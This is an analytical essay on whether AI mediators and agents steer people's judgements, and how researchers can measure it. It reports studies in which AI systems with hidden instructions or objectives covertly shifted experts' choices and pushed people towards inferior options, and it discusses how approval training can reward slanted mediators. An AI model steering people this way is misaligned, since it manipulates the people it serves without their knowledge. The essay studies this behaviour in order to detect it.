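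A group statement resembles an altered survey in that a member reads a text describing what "we" think and may then write a critique of it. If the text slightly misstates the group's position, some members may accept the description and supply their own reasons for it. The comparison is imperfect because the Swedish researchers deceived people about their own past answers, whereas nobody tells a member of a mediated group that the statement is word for word what they wrote. Even so, a fluent, sincere explanation is poor evidence of where an opinion came from.

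### Experts whose choices followed a coin flip

These experiments used quick judgements, and experts working carefully for an hour might understand themselves better. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial summarised in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics for working out what causes what. Each analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, and then recommended whether to extend or end an advisory programme for farmers.

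The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. Analysts could measure productivity by yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost, and they could compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels or by comparing changes over time. They also chose which farms to cover and how to weight the data. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its option and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had been assigned a side.

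The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Russian-language news report on the trial, gives the rate for each decision: 92 per cent for the productivity measure, 90 for the weighting, 82 for the comparison method and 81 for the farms covered. If analysts follow the agent 86 per cent of the time whichever way it leans, they pick a given option in 86 per cent of cases when the agent supports it and in 14 per cent when it supports the alternative. The difference is 72 percentage points, which is also the trial's main estimate (P < 0.001). This is steering in the strict sense, because the question was the same, the people were interchangeable and only the agent's lean changed.

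Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent gave its view. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, they switched in 60 per cent of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6 per cent when it agreed.

The analysts later remembered most of their decisions accurately, but their accounts of how they had reached them were less informative. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's points at least once, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two per cent rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

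That last figure matters more because, as Obozrevatel reports, the agent influenced the people who claimed ownership about as much as it influenced those who gave it the credit. The ownership question would therefore have been almost useless for picking out the independent analysts. Confidence was no better a guide, since Mediafax reports that analysts who followed the agent closely were about as confident as the others.

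The 15 per cent figure is easy to over-read. An analyst asked to justify a choice can properly answer by citing the merits of comparing changes over time, without naming whoever raised them. Some of the agent's points were presumably standard ones that a specialist would already have known. TecnoAndroid, an Italian technology site, also objects that following a convincing and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up one's own judgement.

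Analysts who called the recommendation their own may have been right, because they may have weighed a good argument and accepted it. But an analyst with the opposite coin flip heard a good argument for the other option and usually accepted that one. Both can truthfully say "I was persuaded", even though the coin flip determined the outcome. The paper leaves open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

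The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts recommended extending the programme in 54 per cent of cases when the agent favoured this and in 36 per cent when it did not. TecnoAndroid gives a one-tailed P value of 0.037 for a simple comparison on the overall recommendation and 0.069 for the main analysis, which adjusted for participants' characteristics, so the evidence is suggestive at best. By then the analysts had a numerical result to compare with the productivity gain of about 3 to 4 per cent that the cooperative's board wanted.

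But the earlier choices had helped produce that number. In an exploratory analysis, the leans assigned for the analytical decisions alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common answer. A mediator could influence a citizens' assembly in the same indirect way. If it shapes which costs the members count and whose interests they compare, it may affect the vote without commenting on the proposal, and asking members what swayed their final vote would not reveal this.

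The trial had only 50 participants and covered a single task. The researchers strengthened the agent's leans to measure their effect, and an ordinary model would often lean less or not at all. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, notes that the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report, says that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a trial this small could have detected only a large difference.

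It also studied individuals, and a group might do better or worse. Another member could challenge the agent's argument or supply the missing one. But the analysts knew which messages came from the AI, while members in caucus mediation would find it harder to say whose argument had convinced them.

### "Was it fair or satisfying?"

A mediator can also leave a group worse off without its members noticing, because they do not see what other groups got. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes *Project Deal*, a week-long office market in December 2025 where Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. People represented by the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, got better deals than people represented by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In a survey afterwards, those with the weaker model had not noticed their disadvantage. It was a pilot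 with volunteers, and bargaining is simpler than deliberation, but a mediated group also sees only its own result.

Parisi and colleagues measured both satisfaction and outcomes in their charity task. Across the two studies, 879 participants divided a total of $7,200 among nine charities and gave private allocations before and after each discussion. Groups that agreed more closely had more say over the real donations, which gave participants a reason to seek consensus.

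In the larger study, the consensus score (a measure of agreement from 0 to 100) rose by an average of 28.9 points when groups talked alone, 31.8 with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and 26.4 with one that followed a list of principles for helping discussions that had stalled or settled too soon. Neither facilitator improved significantly on talking alone. Participants nevertheless preferred having a facilitator when asked to choose between the three rounds (P < 0.001), and those who cared more about how the money was allocated were less likely to prefer talking alone.

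Many participants said that the facilitator had made the discussion more inclusive. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion, because participants' shares of the conversation were no more equal with a facilitator than without one, and participants sent slightly fewer messages (14 per discussion instead of 15). In the survey taken right after each round, average agreement with "I felt heard and understood" was also no higher with a facilitator (4.4 out of 5 with either one, 4.5 without). Participants mentioned inclusion mainly when they explained their preference at the end.

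Equal message counts are only one kind of inclusion. A quiet member may have good reason to feel included if the facilitator repeats their single message to the others, so "illusion" is a little strong. The paper also states that participants reported more trust in the process when a facilitator was present, but its published questionnaire has no question about trust. It is safer to conclude that people liked facilitated discussions better, although neither their agreement nor their participation measurably improved.

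### A preference for the busier facilitator

The smaller study gives some idea of what people were rewarding. In it, 68 groups each completed one round with each of three models, which all had the same short instruction to help the group agree on a split.

| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the facilitator per discussion | 226 | 539 | 579 |
| Messages from members per discussion | 12.4 | 10.3 | 10.9 |
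| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| "The mediator made the discussion more productive" (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Average rise in consensus score | 27.9 | 26.2 | 17.3 |

Participants preferred Gemini and GPT to Haiku as facilitators (P < 0.05). Yet when Haiku facilitated, they said more, felt at least as well heard, and converged at least as much. The differences in consensus may be due to chance, since each average has a standard error of about four points. Haiku, the least popular facilitator, also wrote the least, which suggests that participants judged facilitators partly by how much visible work they did.

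A group's satisfaction with its decision reveals little about whether the facilitator steered it, as one published transcript from a round with Gemini shows. The three members were dividing money between two animal charities and a charity for orphans. One had proposed 40, 40 and 20 per cent, another had initially put everything into the animal charities, and the third leaned towards animals without giving figures. After the first member offered to go along with an even split between the animal charities, the facilitator turned this into a formal proposal of 50, 50 and 0 and asked the members one by one to confirm it, though it also invited them to make a case for the orphans. Once they had agreed, one member wrote "i like that we all picked animals!" and another remarked how easy it had been. Both remarks were true, but nothing the members wrote afterwards could show whether they would have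 reached the same split without help or settled on 40, 40 and 20.

### How firm is the evidence that the charity facilitators steered?

Participants' satisfaction is misleading here only if the facilitators changed the allocations. The main evidence that they did is the reduction of up to 5.5 points for the Global Fund for Women, which was larger under the principles-based facilitator than under the summarising one. The summarising facilitator was instructed not to suggest allocations or add ideas of its own.

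The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect changes in consensus, not in allocations to single charities. They compared averages with Welch's t-test, a standard test for a difference between two means, and reported P < 0.001. The paper reports no correction for testing many charities. Nine charities and two facilitators allow eighteen comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.003, which is still well above the reported P values.

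Clustering is a more serious concern. Each group discussed every charity once, so for each charity the larger study's 225 groups divide into three sets of about 75, one for each condition. Three people who have just agreed on a split submit nearly identical figures. A set of 75 groups therefore gives 225 allocations but not many more than 75 independent observations, and the paper reports no adjustment for this.

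If the test treated all 225 people as independent, and members of each group agreed completely, the true standard error would be √3 (about 1.7) times the calculated one. A result at P = 0.001 would then become roughly P = 0.06. The exact calculated P value may be far below 0.001, in which case the effect would remain significant. The test also compared final allocations, not changes from the first ones, so groups that by chance liked the charity less from the start would add to the apparent effect. Parisi and colleagues recorded the first allocations, so a reanalysis by group that adjusted for them could address both problems.

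The smaller study provides weaker evidence. The paper reports that groups with Gemini gave more to an animal-welfare charity than groups without a facilitator, but the smaller study had no unfacilitated rounds. The comparison therefore relies on unfacilitated rounds from the larger study, for which the team recruited participants separately.

So the steering result is a credible lead that needs a planned replication. The argument about satisfaction doesn't depend entirely on it. Even if the facilitators had no effect on the money, people still preferred them without any measured gain in agreement or equality, so their preference reflected something other than those outcomes.

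### Mediators trained to win approval

Approval is a particularly weak test for a mediator trained to win approval. DeepMind, for example, trained the Habermas Machine on participants' ratings and rankings. Developers of most general-purpose chatbots similarly collect people's preferences between pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind of answer people prefer.

A high rating is evidence of fairness only if an unfair mediator would have received a lower one. Training on approval shrinks the difference between the two ratings. If people rate a statement partly for its balance and partly for its clarity, warmth and apparent effort, a model can raise its ratings by improving any of these, and warmth may be easier to learn than balance. After enough training, a balanced mediator and a slanted one could both receive excellent ratings, which would then no longer help to tell them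 apart. Parisi and colleagues similarly conclude from their experiment that preference signals reward facilitators that feel effective even when group outcomes do not improve.

Approval can also favour a one-sided text directly. In a group with four members in favour of a proposal and one against, all five might rate a balanced draft 5 out of 7, while the four rate a draft that favours the majority 6 and the dissenter rates it 2. The one-sided draft would have the higher average, 5.2 against 5.0, and would win a vote by four to one. The extra weight that the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave to minorities suggests that the critique stage counteracted this tendency. Tessler and colleagues had to analyse the texts to detect that extra weight, because the winning vote would have looked much the same without it.

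Approval training can make a mediator clearer and more attentive to what members said, and it doesn't necessarily make the mediator slanted. But it makes members' approval weaker evidence of whether the mediator is slanted.

### What reports and ratings are good for

Participants' ratings still matter, because deliberation exists partly for the sake of its participants. A mediator that steered nobody but left everyone feeling unheard would have failed at part of its job. If members of a citizens' assembly feel that the mediator ignored or patronised them, they may reject the result, and other citizens may have good reason to doubt it. Research on procedural justice, the study of why people accept decisions as fair, finds that people care a great deal about having a voice and being treated with respect. Ratings are the natural way to measure whether participants felt heard and respected.

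Complaints can also expose crude pressure. An experiment published in PNAS in September 2026, which Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises, gives some idea of how well they do this. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people make financial or emotional decisions with the help of an AI adviser. Some advisers were neutral. Others had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option, and some of these also had a set of influence tactics. The hidden objective moved preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial scenarios and up to 20 in emotional ones.

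In the financial scenarios, 97.5 per cent of people called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8 and 78.9 per cent for the two misaligned ones, so on average people did notice something. But an organiser who had used only one of the misaligned advisers would have seen a rating of 87 or 79 per cent and probably been satisfied.

The same figures show that a negative rating is stronger evidence than a positive one. About 21 per cent of people declined to call the lower-rated misaligned adviser helpful, against 2.5 per cent for the neutral one. A negative rating therefore multiplies the odds that a person used the misaligned adviser by about eight, while a positive rating reduces them by only about a fifth, because most people called both advisers helpful. In the emotional scenarios, even negative ratings were sometimes useless for telling the advisers apart, as 86.5 per cent of people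 called one of the misaligned advisers helpful and 87.2 per cent called the neutral one helpful.

These advisers promoted options that the researchers had designed to be worse, such as a product that locks the buyer into a subscription. When a mediator favours one side of a question on which reasonable people disagree, participants have less to notice, so their complaints would probably be a weaker signal of steering.

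Organisers can learn more from surveys by asking questions whose answers they can check. After a discussion, they could list the arguments that came up, ask members whether the mediator or another member raised each one, and compare the answers with the record. If members regularly credit each other with the mediator's points, the mediator is influencing them through arguments they think came from other members, which is a reason for concern on the bypass view. This check would not measure steering, because members could attribute every argument correctly and still end up a full point away from where another mediator would have left them.

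## Can human mediators and human deliberation serve as the yardstick?

Human mediators and human deliberation are useful yardsticks, but neither is free of influence. Human mediators also shift groups' opinions, and the outcome of even a carefully balanced deliberation depends on what its organisers present to participants. If groups with an AI mediator end up half a point away from groups with a human one, either mediator may have caused the difference.

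### What each baseline isolates

Suppose researchers randomly assign many groups, all starting from a mean rating of 4.4, to four conditions. In this invented example, the mean afterwards is 4.4 with no discussion, 4.7 after a discussion without a mediator, 4.9 with human mediators and 5.4 with an AI mediator.

AI-mediated deliberation adds 1.0 point compared with no discussion. This comparison removes the effects of repeated questioning and events in the news, but the 1.0 point still includes the effects of the members' own arguments, conformity and the mediator's influence.

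The difference from unmediated discussion is 0.7 points. This comparison excludes the influence members have on one another without help, but it includes every effect of a mediator, even harmless ones such as keeping people on topic. *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013) describes a 2005 experiment by Fulwider that randomly assigned groups to deliberate with or without a mediator. Opinions were more likely to change in the groups that had a mediator, so part of the 0.7 points could come from having any mediator at all.

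Comparing the AI with human mediators removes that part, to the extent that both do the same job, and leaves 0.5 points. But the comparison also subtracts whatever influence the human mediators had. If they had pushed their groups down by 0.3 points, an AI mediator that pushed nobody would seem to push its groups up by 0.3 points.

The fourth baseline is an earlier human deliberation on the same questions. It takes little extra work because the data already exist, and it can cover dozens of questions at once. However, nobody randomly assigned people to the earlier event or the new one. The participants, year, briefing material and format all differ along with the mediator, so any difference or similarity in the results could have many explanations.

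### Scripted mediators at Yale

Spada and Vreeland ran the most direct test of whether human mediators steer. In autumn 2007, 107 students in an introductory politics course at Yale voted on their own coursework. They decided whether to write three short papers or one short paper and one longer one, and then whether to take a single cumulative final exam or a midterm and a final. The votes were binding on the whole class, and the students did not know they were in an experiment.

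The researchers randomly divided the students in each class section into small groups, 24 in all, and gave each group a graduate student as mediator. The groups discussed each decision for 15 minutes and voted by secret ballot. For each discussion, the researchers randomly assigned the mediator to be neutral or to favour one of the options. Mediators who favoured an option read out three scripted statements supporting it, at the beginning, halfway through and at the end. They could also nod or shake their heads, but could not influence the group in any other way. Neutral mediators read out three statements at the same points without giving an opinion.

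With a neutral mediator, 83 per cent of students voted for the three short papers. This share was about 14 points higher when the mediator argued for that option and 20.5 points lower when the mediator argued against it, a difference of 34.5 points between the two opposed mediators. On the exam question, 94 per cent of students with a neutral mediator voted for the midterm and final, and mediators who argued for the single exam lowered that share by about 20 points. Mediators who argued for the midterm and final had little room to raise it.

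These are large effects for three short statements, especially since some mediators complained that the script left them feeling paralysed. They are also less certain than the published tests suggest. Spada and Vreeland did not adjust their standard errors for the grouping of students because they had formed the groups at random. But group members still influenced one another during the discussion, as they did in the charity task, so their votes were not independent.

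The size of the correction depends on how similar votes within a group were. If the correlation between two members' votes was 0.3 and groups averaged 4.5 members, the standard errors should be √(1 + 3.5 × 0.3), or about 1.4, times as large. The test statistic for the 20.5-point effect would then fall from 2.50 to about 1.75, below the usual threshold of roughly 2. The statistic for the version that accounts for students' initial preferences would fall from 3.40 to about 2.4 and stay above the threshold. Both discussions also produced an effect against the popular option, which makes a chance result less likely.

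The experiment measured the combined effect of the mediator's endorsement, arguments and body language, and it provides little evidence about mediators who keep their opinions to themselves. Spada and Vreeland report that in 2009 Farrar and colleagues compared passive and active mediators, none of whom expressed a view, and found no robust difference in participants' policy opinions. In practice, human mediators are often less restrained. Spada and Vreeland write that one of them attended meetings of the participatory budgeting council in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents help decide how the city spends its money, and saw mediators interrupt, shout, manipulate the agenda and threaten participants.

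### Discussion leaders in São Tomé and Príncipe

The Yale mediators followed scripts, so the experiment shows what a biased human can do, not how much ordinary mediators differ. Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied how much ordinary discussion leaders differ in *The Role of Leaders in Democratic Deliberations*. They used a national deliberation on economic priorities that the United Nations Development Programme had organised in São Tomé and Príncipe, an island state off the west coast of central Africa. Civil society leaders and public officials led the discussions. They were randomly assigned to groups, and some led more than one.

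Nobody told these leaders which side to take. Yet according to Spada and Vreeland's summary of the results, the identity of the leader accounted for more than a third of the variation in outcomes between groups. If the leaders had made no difference, groups with the same leader would have been no more alike than groups with different leaders.

The figure of one third cannot be read directly as the size of the leaders' influence, because leaders will account for some variation by chance even if they have no influence. With k leaders and N groups, the expected share from chance alone is (k − 1)/(N − 1). In an invented example with 30 leaders and 150 groups, that share is 29/149, or 19 per cent, and the standard correction would reduce an observed share of one third to about 17 per cent. Humphreys and colleagues provide separate notes on the interpretation of the figure and on its confidence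 interval.

Humphreys and colleagues also found that opinions moved towards the leaders' own preferences. This evidence is weaker because the researchers recorded those preferences a week after the deliberations, when a leader could already have absorbed the group's view. The researchers consider this unlikely, since leaders would have to be both very influential and very easily influenced. The objection does not affect the differences between leaders, which the researchers could calculate without knowing what any leader believed.

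### Placing an AI mediator among many human mediators

Human mediators differ, so the result of comparing an AI mediator with just one of them depends heavily on which one the researchers chose. A better approach is to recruit many human mediators, randomly assign several groups to each, and see where the AI mediator falls within their spread.

Suppose twenty human mediators each lead ten groups on the same proposal. On average across the mediators, the mean position rating rises by 0.1 points. The twenty individual averages have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.31 points. Some of this spread is sampling noise, because even one mediator would get a different average from a different ten groups. If results vary between groups with the same mediator by a standard deviation of 0.6, the noise in an average over ten groups is 0.6/√10, or 0.19. Removing it gives

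spread between mediators = √(0.31² − 0.19²) ≈ 0.25.

An AI mediator that raises ratings by 0.6 points is (0.6 − 0.1)/0.25 = 2 standard deviations above the human average. If the human mediators' shifts follow a bell curve, only about one in 44 raises ratings more, so this result is a warning sign. An AI mediator that raises them by 0.3 points is 0.8 standard deviations above the average. About one human mediator in five raises them more, so this result is within the ordinary range.

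Leaving the noise in would make the yardstick too lenient. The AI at +0.6 would seem only 1.6 standard deviations out, and even less with fewer groups per mediator. The Habermas Machine experiment cannot supply this comparison because each of its human mediators worked with only one group, so the mediator's effect cannot be separated from the group's.

Even twenty mediators give only a rough estimate of the spread. In this example, a 95 per cent interval for the true spread runs from about 0.15 to 0.4, so the AI at +0.6 could be anywhere from just over one to more than three standard deviations from the mean. The study also needs enough groups for the AI mediator. If the AI had 100, the study would involve 300 groups and 1,500 people for a single proposal.

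The yardstick also depends on who the human mediators are. Recruiting careless or partisan ones would widen the spread and let almost any AI pass, so organisers should choose mediators they would be willing to hire, and do so before seeing any results. But if all twenty share a professional background and political leaning, their average of +0.1 may contain a slant, and an AI with the same slant would look normal.

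An AI mediator whose effect is within the human range can still shift public opinion more than the people it replaces. When twenty human mediators work on the same citizens' assembly, some push opinion up and others push it down, and much of this cancels out. If individual mediators' effects have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, the average effect of twenty has a standard deviation of 0.25/√20, or about 0.06 points. An AI mediator at +0.3 that takes over all their groups moves the assembly 0.2 points further than the average human pool would, which is more than three standard deviations of the pool average. An AI that leads every group should therefore be compared with whole pools of human mediators, although the spread of individual mediators is the right yardstick for an AI that leads one group.

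### What researchers have to match

A comparison between human and AI mediators measures the combined steering effect of all the differences between them. To test whether the AI takes sides, researchers need to match the two on other features that could change opinions.

Training matters because an experienced mediator may draw out arguments that an amateur would miss. Time matters because people who talk for longer have more opportunity to persuade one another, and a human needs minutes to draft a statement that an AI produces in seconds. A longer text has room for more arguments, so its length can affect opinions even if it is balanced. If one arm includes a round of written critiques, the other needs one too. Both arms should also use the same channel, because a human on video conveys age, accent and facial expressions, which an AI typing in a chat window does not.

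Some of these features, such as message length, may be part of how an AI mediator influences people in practice. An organiser deciding whether to replace human mediators would want to know the effect of the AI as it normally works, including its long messages. A researcher testing whether the AI favours one side should hold length constant. One study can make both comparisons by including an AI mediator with its usual settings and another limited to the length of human messages.

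*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) combines several baselines in one experiment. The researchers randomly assigned 281 groups of five to one of four conditions: no facilitator, a one-time message encouraging everyone to share what they knew, a human facilitator, or GPT-4o as facilitator. In the last two conditions, only the facilitator saw the message. The groups had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member saw a different selection of facts, which made the second-best city look like the best, so groups had to pool their information to find the right answer. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o had any information about the cities.

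| | No facilitator | Message | Human | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | | 1.3 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| Groups in which everyone contributed a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups facilitated by GPT-4o mentioned more facts, out of a possible 30, than groups in each of the other three conditions. The increases from the message and from the human facilitator were not statistically significant. A facilitator might help simply by telling people to share, and the message condition tests that possibility. GPT-4o's groups mentioned 1.6 more facts than groups that saw the message, so the instruction alone does not explain the gain.

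The comparison between human and AI facilitators is harder to interpret because the humans were ordinary participants without special training. They sent about nine messages per discussion, averaging nine words each, while GPT-4o sent about seven, averaging 79 words each, which is nearly seven times as much text. GPT-4o also addressed individual members in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the humans. A trained human who called on quiet members as often as GPT-4o did might have done equally well.

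Alsobay and colleagues designed the experiment to measure information sharing, not slant. The choice of city is a crude check on steering, and it did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But the eight-point gap between GPT-4o and no facilitator has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the experiment could have missed a substantial shift. Researchers could test for steering by keeping the four conditions, replacing the fictional cities with a contested proposal, and asking participants to rate their positions before and after the discussion. The team has published the transcripts and software, which would make this easier.

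### Comparing AI conversations with Deliberative Polls

Recruiting dozens of human mediators for every question is expensive, so past deliberations are an attractive baseline. The best-known format is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a representative random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another. The organisers then repeat the survey. The changes in the participants' answers are supposed to show what the public would think given the time and information to consider the issue properly.

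*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses these changes as a standard for judging the influence of language models. Its 65 proposals come from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. Three of the polls were part of the America in One Room series and covered taxes and benefits, climate and energy, and voting reform. The fourth, which Meta commissioned, covered how chatbots should behave.

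The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each to one of twelve topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. They asked three quarters of the participants to discuss their topic with the model, while the rest talked to it about travel. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10 before and after the conversation, which lasted about ten minutes on average. The models' only instruction in the policy conversations was to conceal their name and developer, so that participants would not react to a brand.

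Participants chatted one-to-one with a model and never heard from each other, and the models had no group statement to write. The experiment shows how a conversation with a model changes individuals' views, which may differ from how the same model would change a group's views.

Participants' ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points, in either direction, on the America in One Room proposals and 1.30 points on the chatbot proposals. For the main analysis, the researchers compared each proposal's net shift in the chats with its net shift in the original poll. Proposals that had gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the chats, both for America in One Room (P = 0.02) and for the chatbot poll (P = 0.01).

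Among people who had talked about travel, the association was not significant for either set (P = 0.46 and P = 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the issue caused the similarity. This is plausible, but a significant result in one arm and an insignificant one in the other do not show that the arms differ. The travel arm was a third of the size, so an association was less likely to be detected there. A direct test of whether the association differs between the arms would be more convincing.

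The spread of opinions, measured by the standard deviation of ratings, rose in the chats by 0.11 points on the America in One Room proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was significant (P < 0.01), but the difference from the travel arm was not (P = 0.07). The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and did not change significantly in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, which someone with opposing views would be less likely to do, but they did not test this. The average can therefore move in the same direction as in a human deliberation without opinions converging as they did there.

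### What the similarity between six models shows

The six models did not differ significantly in their influence. Hewitt and colleagues ran one test per topic, covering all of that topic's proposals. Only the test on emissions targets gave a low P value (0.01), and it was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

The result is weaker evidence of similarity than it may seem. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a reasonable guess given their average size, the difference between two models on one proposal has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. That is twice as much as the polls narrowed the gap between the parties. The average size of the changes was also similar across models, but two models can move people equally far in opposite directions.

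Models with similar training may also share a slant, in which case none would stand out. Participants rated GPT-5 as less compelling and less enjoyable than most of the other models, but these ratings were of little help in predicting which model would move opinions most.

### Does matching human deliberation make influence acceptable?

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people who disagree about policy can still agree that Deliberative Polls are a fair way to change minds. A model's influence is then, at first sight, more acceptable if it moves people in the same direction as the polls did. They present this benchmark as a starting point and warn developers not to train models to match it.

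The argument has the advantage that nobody has to decide in advance which opinions are correct. But it depends on the polls being a good standard, and poll organisers have to choose what goes into the briefing materials. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that no one can make this choice neutrally. In the earlier example of closing a street to cars, a briefing might cover ambulance access but leave out the effect on children's asthma. Opinion would then move against closure, and a model that also left out asthma would match the poll. Such shared omissions are quite likely, since the people who write briefings and the models may rely on the same expert reports. Deliberative Polls also use human mediators, whose influence becomes part of the standard.

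The polls also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues excluded immigration and several other issues because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll. They kept the 2023 questions about chatbots, although the models they tested were more capable than any those participants could have used. A model that gives people up-to-date information on such a question may move them away from the old result for good reasons. The format has changed too. As *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* points out, the evidence that Deliberative Polls lead people to considered judgements comes from face-to-face events.

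A more basic difficulty is that a model can produce the same result as human deliberation by different means. Suppose a human deliberation on the street closure lowers the mean rating by one point because residents learn about the ambulances. An AI mediator could lower it by one point by falsely claiming that closure would bankrupt the local shops. The two results would match perfectly on the benchmark, although only the second involves deception. Conversely, a mediator that raised a sound argument the human groups had missed would count as a mismatch. Agreement with a past poll is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for influence to be acceptable.

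Steering on individual proposals can also occur when the association is positive. Suppose four proposals shifted by −0.6, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.6 points in a poll, and a model adds half a point to each, making the shifts −0.1, +0.3, +0.7 and +1.1. The two sets of shifts are perfectly correlated, but with the model the second proposal moves in the opposite direction and the fourth moves almost twice as far. Researchers have to examine the differences proposal by proposal to find this kind of steering.

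The benchmark is best used to flag large divergences for individual investigation, as Hewitt and colleagues recommend. They find divergences that would benefit the model's developer especially worrying. About half of the proposals in their study concern chatbot design, including whether companies may use people's online activity to personalise chatbots. If people who talk to a company's model become more supportive of such personalisation while participants in the poll became less supportive, the company should have to explain why.

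### Running the human and automated versions side by side

Organisers can avoid the problem of dated polls by running the human and automated deliberations at the same time. A Finnish experiment, described by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues in *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, did this with 671 people recruited from a random sample of the population. The researchers randomly assigned participants to meet face to face with human mediators, on Zoom with human mediators, or on an online platform with automated moderation. Everyone received the same briefing materials, followed the same rules and could question experts. The groups of about ten people discussed two citizens' initiatives on drug policy and two on fuel prices and taxes.

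*671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament*, a report by the Finnish public innovation fund Sitra, found that opinion moved the same way in all three conditions. Support for legalising cannabis rose, for instance, and support for cutting fuel tax fell. Because participants were randomly assigned, differences in participants or in the year cannot explain this similarity. The similarity makes it less likely that the automated mediator caused the direction of the shift, although the common briefing and experts could have steered opinion in all three conditions.

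Opinions that moved in the same direction may not have moved equally far. Each condition had only about 22 groups of about ten people, so a moderate difference between conditions would be hard to detect. Lindell and colleagues had predicted that opinion changes would not differ between the three conditions, and supporting that prediction requires an equivalence test.

The result may also be weak evidence about mediators that write. An automated mediator can run a meeting without producing any text about the issue. *Achieving Parity with Human Moderators* (Gelauff, Nikolenko and colleagues, 2023) describes a video platform that manages the speaker queue and the agenda, and nudges participants. A system limited to such tasks can influence who speaks and for how long, but it cannot add an argument, leave one out of a summary or attribute to the group something it didn't say.

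## What does swapping in a mediator with a different slant show?

In a mediator swap, researchers randomly assign groups to mediators with opposed slants and compare the groups' final ratings. A gap too large to be chance means that steering occurred, whether or not anyone noticed it. But the swap cannot detect steering common to both mediators.

Researchers have tested opposed slants on people who were writing alone or talking to a chatbot, and the slants changed their opinions. No one seems to have run the same test on a mediator in a live group yet.

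### How to run a mediator swap

For the proposal to close a street to cars, the researchers first need one mediator whose writing tends to favour closure and another whose writing tends to oppose it. The simplest method is to give one language model two different hidden instructions.

They then check the slants on held-out opinions, which come from past groups and were not used to build the mediators. A mediator that shows its slant reliably on the opinions its designers worked with may not do so on new ones. Both mediators draft group statements from the same held-out opinions, and raters who don't know which mediator wrote a statement judge how far it leans.

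Next, the researchers randomly assign whole groups to the mediators. Both mediators should have the same message length, number of drafts, time limits and readiness to agree with people. *AI-Supported Information Seeking*, an undated preprint, found that biased information from an AI system strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, and that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had a smaller, separate effect. If one mediator were more sycophantic than the other, the swap would mix the effect of sycophancy with the effect of slant.

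Finally, members rate the proposal again privately, and the researchers compare the average change under each mediator. They should try to get final ratings even from people who leave early, since a one-sided mediator may drive away the members who disagree with it. Participants cannot know about the slant beforehand, so the researchers have to explain it afterwards.

### What the two shifts reveal

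Suppose the mean rating falls by 0.1 points on the seven-point scale in groups whose mediator opposes closure, and rises by 0.5 points in groups whose mediator favours it. Steering between the two mediators is the whole gap, 0.6 points. If the slants are equally strong, each shift combines a common movement c with a push s towards the mediator's side:

c + s = +0.5

c − s = −0.1

This gives c = 0.2, the midpoint, and s = 0.3, half the gap. The slant moves groups by 0.3 points in either direction, and both sets of groups share a movement of +0.2.

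That common movement may come from the members' own arguments, if the better ones favour closure. It may also come from a slant that both mediators share. For example, the underlying model might be so biased towards pedestrian streets that an instruction to oppose closure only partly cancels the bias. The two shifts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Running groups without a mediator would help, because a rise of 0.2 points in those groups too would make a shared slant less likely.

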